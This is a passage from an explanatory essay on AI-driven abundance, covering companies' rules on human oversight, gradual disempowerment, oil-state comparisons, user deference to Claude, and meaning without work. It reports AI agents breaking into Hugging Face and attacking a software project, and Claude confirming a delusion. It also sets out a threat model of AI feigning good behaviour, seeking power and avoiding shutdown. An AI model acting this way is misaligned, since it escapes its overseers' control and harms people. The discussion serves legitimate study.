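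Competition could push people to hand over decisions before anyone has checked how well AI makes them. In a CBS interview in February, Amodei said fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if its enemies deploy them first. Unlike the argument about hospital beds, this one depends on what an opponent does, and a country could accept it without evidence that its own weapons make better decisions than soldiers do.

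### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have each published rules for how their models should treat human control. OpenAI describes the latest version of its rules in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), and THE Journal summarises Microsoft's in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

| Rules | Main principle | Oversight and shutdown |
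|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation; human agency is one of four other values | Models act within OpenAI's limits and under human oversight |
| Microsoft's draft code, September 2026 | Human control ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing the task | Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules |
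| Anthropic's constitution for Claude, January 2026 | For now, not undermining human oversight generally comes before Claude's other values | Claude may object or decline to help, but may not deceive, sabotage or resist correction |

Microsoft's draft is the strictest about control, which fits what the company has promised since it set up its superintelligence team. Suleyman said then that it would put human control ahead of maximum capability (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* distinguishes containment (securing and controlling a system) from alignment (making it care enough about people not to harm them) and argues that containment is necessary. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version from 2027.

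Anthropic's constitution comes closest to addressing the question in the dispute. It gives priority to oversight because training is imperfect, and a model could have bad values without knowing it. Anthropic expects to let AI act more independently as trust grows, but it considers giving AI irrevocable power over important matters a much larger step, which it wants to avoid for now. This roughly matches the distinction between letting AI make reversible decisions and giving it final authority. The words "for now" allow for what some employees reportedly expect to happen later.

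Published rules do not guarantee good behaviour. OpenAI already had a Model Spec when its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer. The rules also do not settle whose control counts. A model that carries out a hospital's intentions could apply a rule that the patients have never accepted, because the hospital is the customer. Under the rules, models should not resist when people take authority back, but the hospital could still dismiss every doctor who knows how to do the AI's job.

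## How people could lose control of an abundant economy

People could lose control of an automated economy without choosing to hand authority to AI. This could happen slowly, as companies, governments and audiences need people less and less, or suddenly, if AI systems more capable than people pursue aims nobody intended. In the slow case, goods might stay plentiful throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have little influence over where civilisation is heading. The loss of influence would be permanent if they had no realistic way to regain it.

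### Why societies have served the people in them

Kulveit and colleagues, whose 2025 paper gave gradual disempowerment its name, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people act deliberately to influence them, by voting, striking and boycotting companies. The larger reason is that these systems need people to run. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

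A café can sell coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, so what ordinary people want largely determines what companies produce.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants more revenue and a capable army has reason to build schools and keep its citizens healthy. Even the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, which helped turn both countries into democracies two generations later. Soldiers can also refuse orders. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

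Parts of a culture, such as songs, religions and political ideas, survive only if people care about them and pass them on, which limits how much they can harm those people. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. If AI systems could spread ideas among themselves, an idea could outlast the people it harmed.

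AI could take over all of these roles, and each replacement could look sensible. A company that has people approve every investment may lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. If students expect AI to do a job within ten years, fewer will train for it, and the resulting shortage will give employers another reason to automate.

Being needed for their work does not by itself give people power. Plantation owners in the Americas depended on enslaved workers, who had no say in how they worked or were governed. After the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, English peasants won higher wages and more freedom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually responded to the shortage of labour by binding peasants to the land. Work gives people leverage only where they can withhold it, so laws and institutions have mattered too. The dispute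 over gradual disempowerment is largely about whether laws and institutions could still protect people if their work were no longer needed.

### Richer, but with less say

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks. For example, if output grew fiftyfold and household spending tripled, household spending would fall from 70% of output to about 4% (0.7 × 3 ÷ 50). People could buy three times as much as before, but nearly all economic activity would serve other purposes, such as building more computing infrastructure.

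The paper compares the cultural side of this outcome to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

In the extreme outcome, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If a family spends 30% of its income on housing and energy, and its income triples while those prices rise tenfold, the same housing and energy would take its entire income, though entertainment and advice might be free.

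### How one loss speeds up another

Companies, governments and cultural movements can use their influence on one another against people as easily as for them, so people cannot count on a healthy state to correct the economy or a healthy culture to correct the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. A similar process could occur with AI.

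1. A company replaces most of its staff, and its profits grow.
2. It spends some of the profits on lobbying against limits on automation and on media that present automation favourably.
3. The government collects more of its revenue from such companies and less from wages, so it has more reason to please them and less reason to please workers.
4. People get their news and much of their company from AI systems that the same companies run, and find it harder to organise.
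5. With less opposition, more companies replace their staff.

People could lose power this way even if nobody wanted them to and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each system with its users would not be enough to prevent this.

Remedies can also move the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, the payments make up for lost wages, but citizens come to depend on a state they used to fund. Officials given the power to protect people from AI propaganda could also use it to decide what people may hear.

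The paper proposes measuring AI's share of national income separately, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and developing AI delegates to represent individual citizens. It describes limits on AI as likely stopgaps, because countries that give up growth to keep people in charge could fall behind those that don't. According to the paper, no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

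### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes the argument about states more specific by comparing AI with oil. Richard Auty coined the term "resource curse" in 1993 for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse in the long run than countries without them. Krugman notes that the idea is controversial. Drago and Laine rely on a political version of it. *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?* (Frankel, 2026) rejects a different version, in which oil and gas crowd out manufacturing, citing experience in the United States, Norway, Chile and Australia.

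One argument is that governments and companies look after people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A state funded by oil has little financial reason to educate anyone beyond the few people needed to produce it. AI could put every government in a similar position by replacing taxes on millions of wages with revenue from a few companies.

Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in two ways. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also need human soldiers and officials, but AI and robots could replace them.

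*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue and 30% of Norway's, while mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Norway and the Congo get almost the same share of their revenue from natural resources, so something besides the source of revenue must explain why Norway ranks near the top of the world in human development while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

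### What Norway had before the oil

Norway's income per person was 40% below Denmark's in 1900 and 12% above it in 2006 (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011, *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*). When oil production began in 1973, Norway already had a long-established democracy in which nearly all adults could vote, a capable bureaucracy, a strong labour movement, and a law defining the oil reserves as common property. The economist Thorvaldur Gylfason, writing for VoxEU, estimates that the state has since collected about 80% of the resource rent, the profit beyond an ordinary return.

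Democracy affected how Norway spent its oil money. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150, and oil brings in another 30. If the government uses the 30 for a tax cut proportional to income, each person gets 10% of what they earn, so the middle earner gains 4. Public services that benefit everyone equally would be worth 6 to each person, so the three lowest earners, a majority, prefer services. Mehlum and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why Norway combines expensive petrol with good public health care, while many less democratic oil exporters combine cheap petrol with poor public health care.

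Equatorial Guinea had no such institutions when its oil boom began in the 1990s. Teodoro Obiang had seized power in 1979, and his circle kept most of the oil money. In 2010, 109 young children still died per thousand births, down from 263 in 1971. The contrast with Norway suggests that good institutions have to be in place before the wealth arrives. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

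Oman was also an autocracy and had about the same resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea, yet its child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 over the same period. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is therefore wrong to list Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970 during an armed rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would have this effect in an autocracy with advanced AI, because the government could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones.

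Norway shows that a good democracy can survive getting a third of its revenue from a resource, but it never became a state that needed nobody's work. The share of its adults in the labour force rose from about 65% in 1970 to 80% in 2006, because public spending on education and childcare helped many more women to take jobs. The labour movement that pressed for sharing the oil wealth was also strong because industry needed workers. We therefore can't infer from Norway whether a good democracy could survive getting nearly all of its revenue from machines.

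Norway's example also supports acting early. Norway settled who owned its oil before anyone was getting rich from it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* similarly recommends that governments pass taxes on AI before they lose their reason to do so.

### Giving up judgement in conversations with AI

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about whole societies is hard to test while people still do most of the work. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of what happens to individuals. It examined 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

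A small AI model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that users would come to believe something false, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. A privacy tool grouped similar conversations so that researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages. Anthropic reports these approximate rates.

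| Risk | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Borrowed values | The user trusts only Claude to judge right and wrong | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against one's own values | The user leaves decisions in many parts of life to Claude | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Conversations that could seriously distort a user's beliefs are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

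Users usually took part willingly, asking Claude what to do or whether they were in the right and seldom objecting to the answer. Some had it write every message to a romantic partner and specify how many hours to wait before sending each one. A few later said things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. It was above average when they seemed to have acted on a false belief, probably because they still believed it. A company that trained its models only to please users in the moment could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also used 360 artificial prompts to test one of Anthropic's preference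 models, which score possible answers during training. The model didn't encourage or discourage such behaviour much.

The rates are rough. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level, but on the four-level scale used, a "moderate" case rated "severe" would still meet that standard. Because severe cases are so rare, even a few false alarms could greatly inflate the rates. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 conversations as severe for false beliefs, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate (0.05% out of 0.076%). The rates could also be too low, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and missed harm that built up over months or that users never mentioned.

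Among conversations that users rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the study could not establish whether people, the models or the users who leave ratings had changed. It does show that some people willingly give up their own judgement and like doing so at the time. This supports the claim, part of the argument about gradual disempowerment, that people may not resist a loss of control that feels helpful.

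### Sudden loss through misaligned AI

People could lose control slowly even if every AI system obeyed its owner, whereas the sudden route starts with systems that disobey.

1. Developers do not write an AI's aims directly. They reward behaviour that looks good, and several different aims can produce the same behaviour.
2. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any aim, so a system with the wrong aims has reason to seek them and to avoid being shut down.
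3. A capable system could work out that people would correct it if they knew its aims, and behave well until they could no longer stop it.
4. An abundant economy would run huge numbers of such systems and give them laboratories, factories and networks.

The argument's first three steps could be wrong, because training might produce good aims or researchers might detect bad ones. But the argument directly challenges optimism about AGI, since a system that could cure most diseases could also do enormous harm. The slow route would make the danger worse, because a country that had replaced its soldiers and officials with AI would already have given a misaligned system most of what it needed to take over.

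Some of the people who build these systems say they cannot yet rule this out. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote, "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

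Critics say that such warnings advertise the companies' products and invite rules that favour the largest firms. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the New York politician Alex Bores, who points out that OpenAI has fought state proposals for compulsory outside audits. This is a good reason to judge companies by what they lobby for. The critics' argument explains Coxon's statement less well, since he gave up his job to make it. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, not a calculation, but it is not unusual. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad from losing control of AI at 10%.

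Experience with current systems gives the worry some support. In addition to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, though the institute reported no harm. These incidents show that developers cannot yet reliably keep capable systems within limits, but not that any system has a lasting aim of gaining power.

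### Can people keep power without work?

The most common objection to the slow route is that people would still have votes and laws. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes organising AI agents as corporations, argues that governments could redistribute the agents' earnings, and that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies. Voters would have a motive to support redistribution. In the example of the five earners, the middle earner gained 4 from a tax cut and 6 from shared services. If that person's wages fell to zero, the tax cut would be worth nothing, but the services would still be worth 6.

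Even if people keep the vote and have a motive to secure their share of the abundance, they may vote in ways that do not secure it. *What is Work For?* (2026) reviews research on workers exposed to automation. These workers do respond when they vote, but many turn to right-wing populist parties that often do not support more generous welfare. Compensating them with benefits has not prevented this.

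Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss of control but not feedback that slows it, such as protest, organised opposition and changes of public mood. Some of this slowing feedback has already occurred. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused some of their work.

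Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those who hold back lose out to competitors. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Jedlička's criticism gives reason to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness, but not to expect a good outcome, since he thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

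AI could also strengthen citizens. A personal AI could read a thousand-page bill overnight and point out the paragraph that affects its user's pension. Today, only lobbyists can afford to pay someone to do this. AI mediators like the Habermas Machine could help large groups find a common position. Kulveit and colleagues' own proposal for AI delegates also relies on AI being able to strengthen citizens. However, lobbyists would have AI too, and a delegate that runs on a large company's computers might not act in its user's interest when the user and the company disagree.

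Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has developed this possibility into a positive scenario and argues that people need not become bystanders. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people can settle many conflicts by bargaining if their rights are clear and bargaining is cheap. It is usually too expensive for thousands of people to negotiate with a company, but AI agents could do it for them.

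Suppose a noisy data centre would earn an extra $2 million a year by running at night, and quiet nights are worth $500 a year to each of 5,000 neighbours, or $2.5 million in total. If the neighbours have a legal right to quiet, the company cannot offer enough to buy it, and the nights stay quiet. If the company has the right to make noise, the neighbours' agents would have to raise at least $2 million a year to stop it. The neighbours could afford that today, but not if they had lost their wages and could pay only $100 each. Easier bargaining therefore helps people who have either money or legal rights. Krier's scenario is a good answer to the claim that nobody can coordinate against gradual disempowerment, but it depends on people securing those rights while they still have influence.

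### Optimists who argue for control

Many optimistic accounts assume that people will stay in control. Most economic models of full automation assume that the machines work for their owners, and Trammell and Patel assume that property law survives. Musk's high income and Altman's 2021 fund assume a government that can still collect the money and is willing to pay it out. Amodei's 2024 essay also assumes that people keep control. Hassabis says radical abundance depends on it but does not explain how to keep it.

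Others argue for control, but their proposals usually address only one of the two dangers. Microsoft's plan for containing and aligning its models addresses disobedient AI, but obedient AI could still make workers and voters unnecessary. Krier's bargaining agents address the slow loss of influence, but they would be useless or harmful if they were misaligned. Amodei's 2026 proposals for slowing AI development could help with both dangers by giving researchers and legislators more time, but they don't include a plan for how either group should use it.

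In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that worrying only about rogue AI is too narrow, and that the main concern should be how much power a superintelligent system gives to anyone, including its user. For example, a perfectly obedient system could help a doomsday cult make a plague. If he is right, solving alignment would remove one way of losing control, but governments would still have to decide who may give such a system orders and which orders it must refuse.

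## Whether plenty without the need to work makes lives go well

If people kept control of an automated economy and everyone received a generous share of its output, they would still have to find something to do with their time. The economist John Maynard Keynes worried about this in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a century humanity would solve, or come close to solving, its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence. People would then face what he called their permanent problem, how to use their freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

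### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes expected the standard of living in the richer countries to rise four- to eightfold in a hundred years, assuming no important wars and no large increase in population. He thought people would share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, partly because most would need some work to be content.

Keynes's argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of need. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs would put them above their neighbours. Keynes thought growth could soon satisfy absolute needs, but that relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general level of wealth.

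He also expected many people to cope badly with leisure. He called the rich of his day an "advance guard" for a life without the need to work, and thought most of them had failed disastrously at it. Later evidence is less bleak. In surveys of several thousand millionaires published in 2018, people who had earned their fortunes were only slightly happier than those who had inherited or married into them.

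Keynes was nearly right about how much incomes would grow, despite a world war and a fourfold rise in the world's population. American output per person is now about seven times its 1929 level. But he was wrong about working hours. Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015) reports that the average full-time American workweek fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. It has barely changed since, and was 38.5 hours in 2012.

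Friedman's main explanation is inequality. The median American family's income grew by 2.8% a year after inflation between 1947 and 1973, but by only 0.3% a year from 1973 to 2012. At the average rate for the whole period, it would grow to about three and a half times its starting level in a century, which is less than the lowest figure Keynes gave. Most families therefore never received the income that was supposed to make them want more free time. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* gives a similar explanation but dates the change to the 1980s.

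The timing fits Friedman's account, but the behaviour of the rich does not. The account implies that people with the highest incomes should have cut back first, yet from about 1980 long hours became more common among the best-paid American men and less common among the worst-paid. Friedman accepts that habit, social pressure to consume, and more pleasant jobs now that few people do farm work also contributed. National policies and customs probably matter too, since Germans work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans.

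Americans could work the 15-hour week that Keynes predicted and still be much richer than they were in 1929. Output per person is now about 7 times its 1929 level, so cutting the week from 38.5 hours to 15 at today's output per hour would leave it at about 2.7 times that level (7 × 15 ÷ 38.5), roughly where it was in 1970. Few people seem to want this, perhaps because they would fall far behind neighbours who kept working full time. Full automation would remove the trade-off between income and free time, so today's long hours do not show that people would be unhappy without work.

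### A thousand dollars a month for three years

The largest American experiment with unconditional cash tested what people do when they can afford to work a little less. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, recruited 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. From late 2020 to late 2023, it paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and $50 a month to the other 2,000. The larger payment raised average household income, which was about $30,000 a year, by nearly 40%.

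Those who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of jobs and little sign of extra education, except perhaps among the youngest participants, though they had hoped the money would let people hold out for better jobs or train for new ones.

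Households spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group, with the largest increases for food, rent and transport. They also gave more help to friends and relatives. So most recipients used the payment for ordinary needs and kept working. This contradicts the fear that cash makes people idle, as well as the hope that it transforms their lives.

In the first year, recipients were less stressed and had less trouble affording food. These benefits had faded by the second year, and by then the researchers could rule out even small improvements in mental health. Recipients used more medical care, but neither surveys nor blood tests showed any improvement in physical health over the three years. Prices rose by about 18% during the study, so the last payment bought about 15% less than the first, but inflation affected the comparison group too.

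An older Canadian programme had more encouraging results. In the 1970s the government guaranteed an income to everyone in the town of Dauphin, Manitoba. The economist Evelyn Forget later found that hospital admissions had fallen by 8.5% compared with similar places. Including a whole town may have helped, because people's friends had more security too. But Forget compared Dauphin with other places after the fact. OpenResearch assigned payments at random, so its disappointing health results are stronger evidence.

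Winning a lottery comes closer to lasting wealth. In Sweden, researchers found that more than a decade after winning large prizes, people were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller and less certain. Most winners kept working. Winners earned only about $1,100 a year less for each $100,000 they won.

### Does more income make people happier?

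In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out a paradox: richer people tend to be happier than poorer people in the same country, but a country's average happiness does not seem to rise over the long run as the country grows richer. About a third of American adults described themselves as very happy in the early 1970s, and almost as many did in 2018, although output per person had more than doubled. One explanation is that people judge their income by comparing it with other people's. If so, a rise in income adds much less to a person's happiness when everyone else's income rises too.

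Other economists dispute the paradox. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2008 that people in rich countries are happier than people in poor ones, by about as much as comparisons between rich and poor people within a country would predict. They also found that growth often brings greater life satisfaction. The United States could be an exception because, as Friedman's figures suggest, so little of its growth reached ordinary families.

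Researchers have also disagreed about whether money stops making people happier above a certain income. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that daily emotional wellbeing stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth, who used a phone app to ask employed Americans how they felt at random moments, found no such limit in 2021. Kahneman and Killingsworth then analysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral partner. They reported in 2023 that happiness levels off at about $100,000 among the least happy fifth of people and keeps rising with income for everyone else. The least happy may be suffering from things that more money cannot relieve, such as grief or depression.

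The effect is small, however. Between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, which is about four doublings, typical happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale. Each doubling goes with roughly the same gain, a little over one point, so a tenfold rise in income would add about four points. This estimate holds only if growth for everyone would help each person as much as being richer than other people does now, which Easterlin denies.

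For someone who can't afford food or medicine, abundance would matter far more than four points suggests. But most people in rich countries would gain much less in happiness than in income.

### People without jobs today

Unemployment usually makes people unhappy, and lost income is only part of the reason. In a 1990s study of German households, Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found that losing a job reduced men's life satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain.

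Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory closed at the start of the Depression. People had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging them. Men lost track of what they had done during the day. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job provides a timetable, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* adds skills, care and bargaining power to the list, and proposes judging a society without work by what replaces each of these.

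Retired people lack jobs too, yet many are content. Those who choose when to stop generally do better than those forced out by illness or redundancy, and people who leave unpleasant jobs can gain a lot. But deaths among American men rise by about 2% at 62, when many first claim their public pensions, possibly because some become lonelier or less active after retiring.

Unemployment hurts people partly because it breaks a social norm. When long-term unemployed Germans reach retirement age, they become more satisfied with their lives, although their daily routine hardly changes. British data show that losing a job hurts people less if their partner or many of their neighbours are also out of work. If nobody had a job, people would not have to feel like failures for being out of work.

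This evidence does not show that a whole society would be happy without work, because all of it comes from settings where most of today's economy is still in place.

| Evidence | What people gained or lost | What remained unlike a society without work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch payments | Modest extra income | Payments ended after three years, and most participants still needed wages |
| Lottery prizes | Lasting wealth | Friends and neighbours still had jobs |
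| Happiness surveys | Nothing; they compare people with different incomes | Killingsworth's participants all had jobs |
| Unemployment | Free time, but less income and status | Other people saw having a job as normal |
| Retirement | Free time and usually a pension | Retired people could look back on decades of work |

The differences could make full automation better or worse than the evidence suggests. Full automation would remove the stigma of unemployment, but it would also remove the working world that retired people now advise, volunteer for and prepare their grandchildren to join. Schools now spend years preparing children for jobs, and nobody knows how teenagers would behave if they grew up never expecting to be useful to an employer.

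### What stays scarce when incomes multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch wrote a book about Keynes's relative needs, "Social Limits to Growth" (1976). Hirsch, who coined the term "positional goods", compared the competition for them to a crowd watching a parade. One person who stands on tiptoe sees better, but if everyone does, nobody sees better and everyone is less comfortable.

Suppose ten houses overlook a lake and a hundred families want one. The tenth-richest family can pay $30,000 a year in rent and the eleventh can pay $29,000, so the rent settles between the two. If all incomes rise tenfold, those families can pay $300,000 and $290,000. The rent also rises tenfold, and the same ten families live by the lake. Robots could build more houses in front of the existing ones, but the new houses would block the view from the old ones.

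Full automation could make this competition more bitter. A family that wants a lakeside house today can work longer, move to a better-paid job or start a business. If all income came from capital and public payments, the richest families would always outbid the others, and no family could move up by working harder. People might tolerate a fixed ranking if it affected only houses, but it could also determine whose children met the most powerful people.

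Some positional competition would disappear. One of Hirsch's main examples was education, where students need ever higher degrees to stay ahead of other applicants for the same jobs. Without jobs to compete for, they could study whatever interested them. Free time also seems less positional than money. In a 1998 survey at Harvard, about half of respondents said they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Far fewer would accept less vacation time in order to have more than other people.

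Governments could limit what wealth can buy, for example by opening lakeshores to the public or allocating rare places by lottery. People could also compete in more activities. A hundred people who care only about chess have one champion, but if they split their interest among twenty activities, such as chess, baking and singing, there can be twenty champions. People already compete this way in hobbies, although someone who wins a baking prize may still envy the very rich.

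### Purpose in Bostrom's "Deep Utopia"

Even people who don't mind losing their jobs might mind being useless in the rest of their lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about the dangers of superintelligent AI in 2014. His next book, *Deep Utopia*, assumes that people have built it safely, governed it well and used it to create enormous wealth. In a review with the same title, Hammerton (2024) describes Bostrom's change of subject as a move from the existential threat of AI to an "existentialist" one.

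Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, nobody needs human labour, so people fill their time with hobbies, family and other things they now do outside work. Under deep redundancy, much of that loses its point too. A pill could keep people healthy better than exercise does, a machine might put a language straight into their brains without any study, and an AI could predict which design they would like best for their homes. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* highlights his suggestion that AI could even be a better parent.

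Bostrom also imagines that technology would make human nature "entirely malleable", so people could alter their brains to never feel bored. But someone who enjoys counting blades of grass all day because of a brain implant hardly has an enviable life, since removing boredom doesn't give them anything worthwhile to do.

He offers several answers that support one another:

- People could feel enormous pleasure, which he thinks is easy to undervalue because it sounds shallow.
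- Their experience could have more content, such as beauty, understanding or spiritual insight.
- They could do more things for their own sake.
- They could adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to put a ball in a hole using only clubs.
- They could take part in traditions and relationships that require a person to act.

Traditions and relationships may offer more than games do. If a woman wants her brother to speak at their father's funeral, an AI that gave a better speech would not satisfy that wish. Bostrom also considers a "gift of purpose", in which one person gives another a goal. For example, a friend might sincerely care whether you climb a certain hill without help, so a machine could not do it for you. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists further suggestions, including making the universe more interesting.

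Chess offers some evidence that artificial purposes can satisfy people. Computers are far stronger than any human player, yet the largest chess website has more than 200 million registered accounts. But almost all those players also have jobs, studies or families that need them, and chess may be satisfying partly because it is a break from things that matter more.

The philosopher John Danaher raised a harder version of the problem in 2019. He worries that automation cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world. If AI finds every cure, wins every legal case and prevents every war, people can still be busy, but none of those good results are due to them. The philosopher Susan Wolf's account of meaning supports a similar worry. She thinks a life is meaningful when a person loves something worth loving and engages with it well, so devotion to endless crossword puzzles isn't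 enough, however fulfilling it feels.

A defender of Bostrom could reply that much of what is worth loving doesn't depend on being useful. A father who reads badly to his daughter still gives her something a perfect machine reader cannot, because she wants her father. This reply works well for people with close relationships, but less well for those who have few, or whose main satisfaction came from being the nurse or engineer others relied on. Such people would lose more from no longer being needed than they gained from cheap goods.

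In Marginal Revolution's *My talk at DeepMind* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen predicts the opposite problem, that people will struggle to the point of exhaustion with "all the meaning my life will have". He reports that AI has made him busier because he can do so much more. He also thinks that many jobs will still need people, though total leisure will probably increase. His experience may be typical of ambitious people while AI is a tool, but it is weak evidence about deep redundancy, in which AI could do the work without him.

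### How a happy society could still go wrong

Suppose people also solved the problem of purpose. In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that the result could still be far worse than it might have been.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even in a society with abundance and freedom, a single flaw could destroy most of the society's value without anyone living there noticing. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. A liberal might think this is close to the best possible outcome, but it could still have such a flaw. Slavery and the subjugation of women often seemed normal in the past, and Moorhouse and MacAskill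 think factory farming may be a moral catastrophe today.

A society with plenty could still go wrong by acting on a mistaken idea of wellbeing. Philosophers disagree about whether wellbeing consists of good experiences, of getting what one wants, or of having things such as knowledge and friendship that are good in themselves. Today these views usually support the same policies, since medicine and education improve lives on all three. An advanced civilisation could make them conflict by creating beings that feel constant bliss but know nothing and love nobody. Filling the future with such beings would waste most of its potential if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, but if only pleasure matters, it would be wasteful to fill it with ordinary human lives instead.

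Other possible flaws are the mistreatment of digital beings and a bad division of resources in space. To show how such flaws compound, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of many factors. If there are ten factors and society achieves 80% on each, the future has about 11% of its maximum value (0.8¹⁰).

MacAskill uses a similar estimate to set priorities. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and a future without catastrophe would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing the risk would add 2% of the best future's value (0.2 × 10%). Making a future without catastrophe as good as possible would add 72% (0.8 × 90%), 36 times as much. He acknowledges that improving the distant future may be much harder than preventing disasters, and considers this the strongest objection to his approach.

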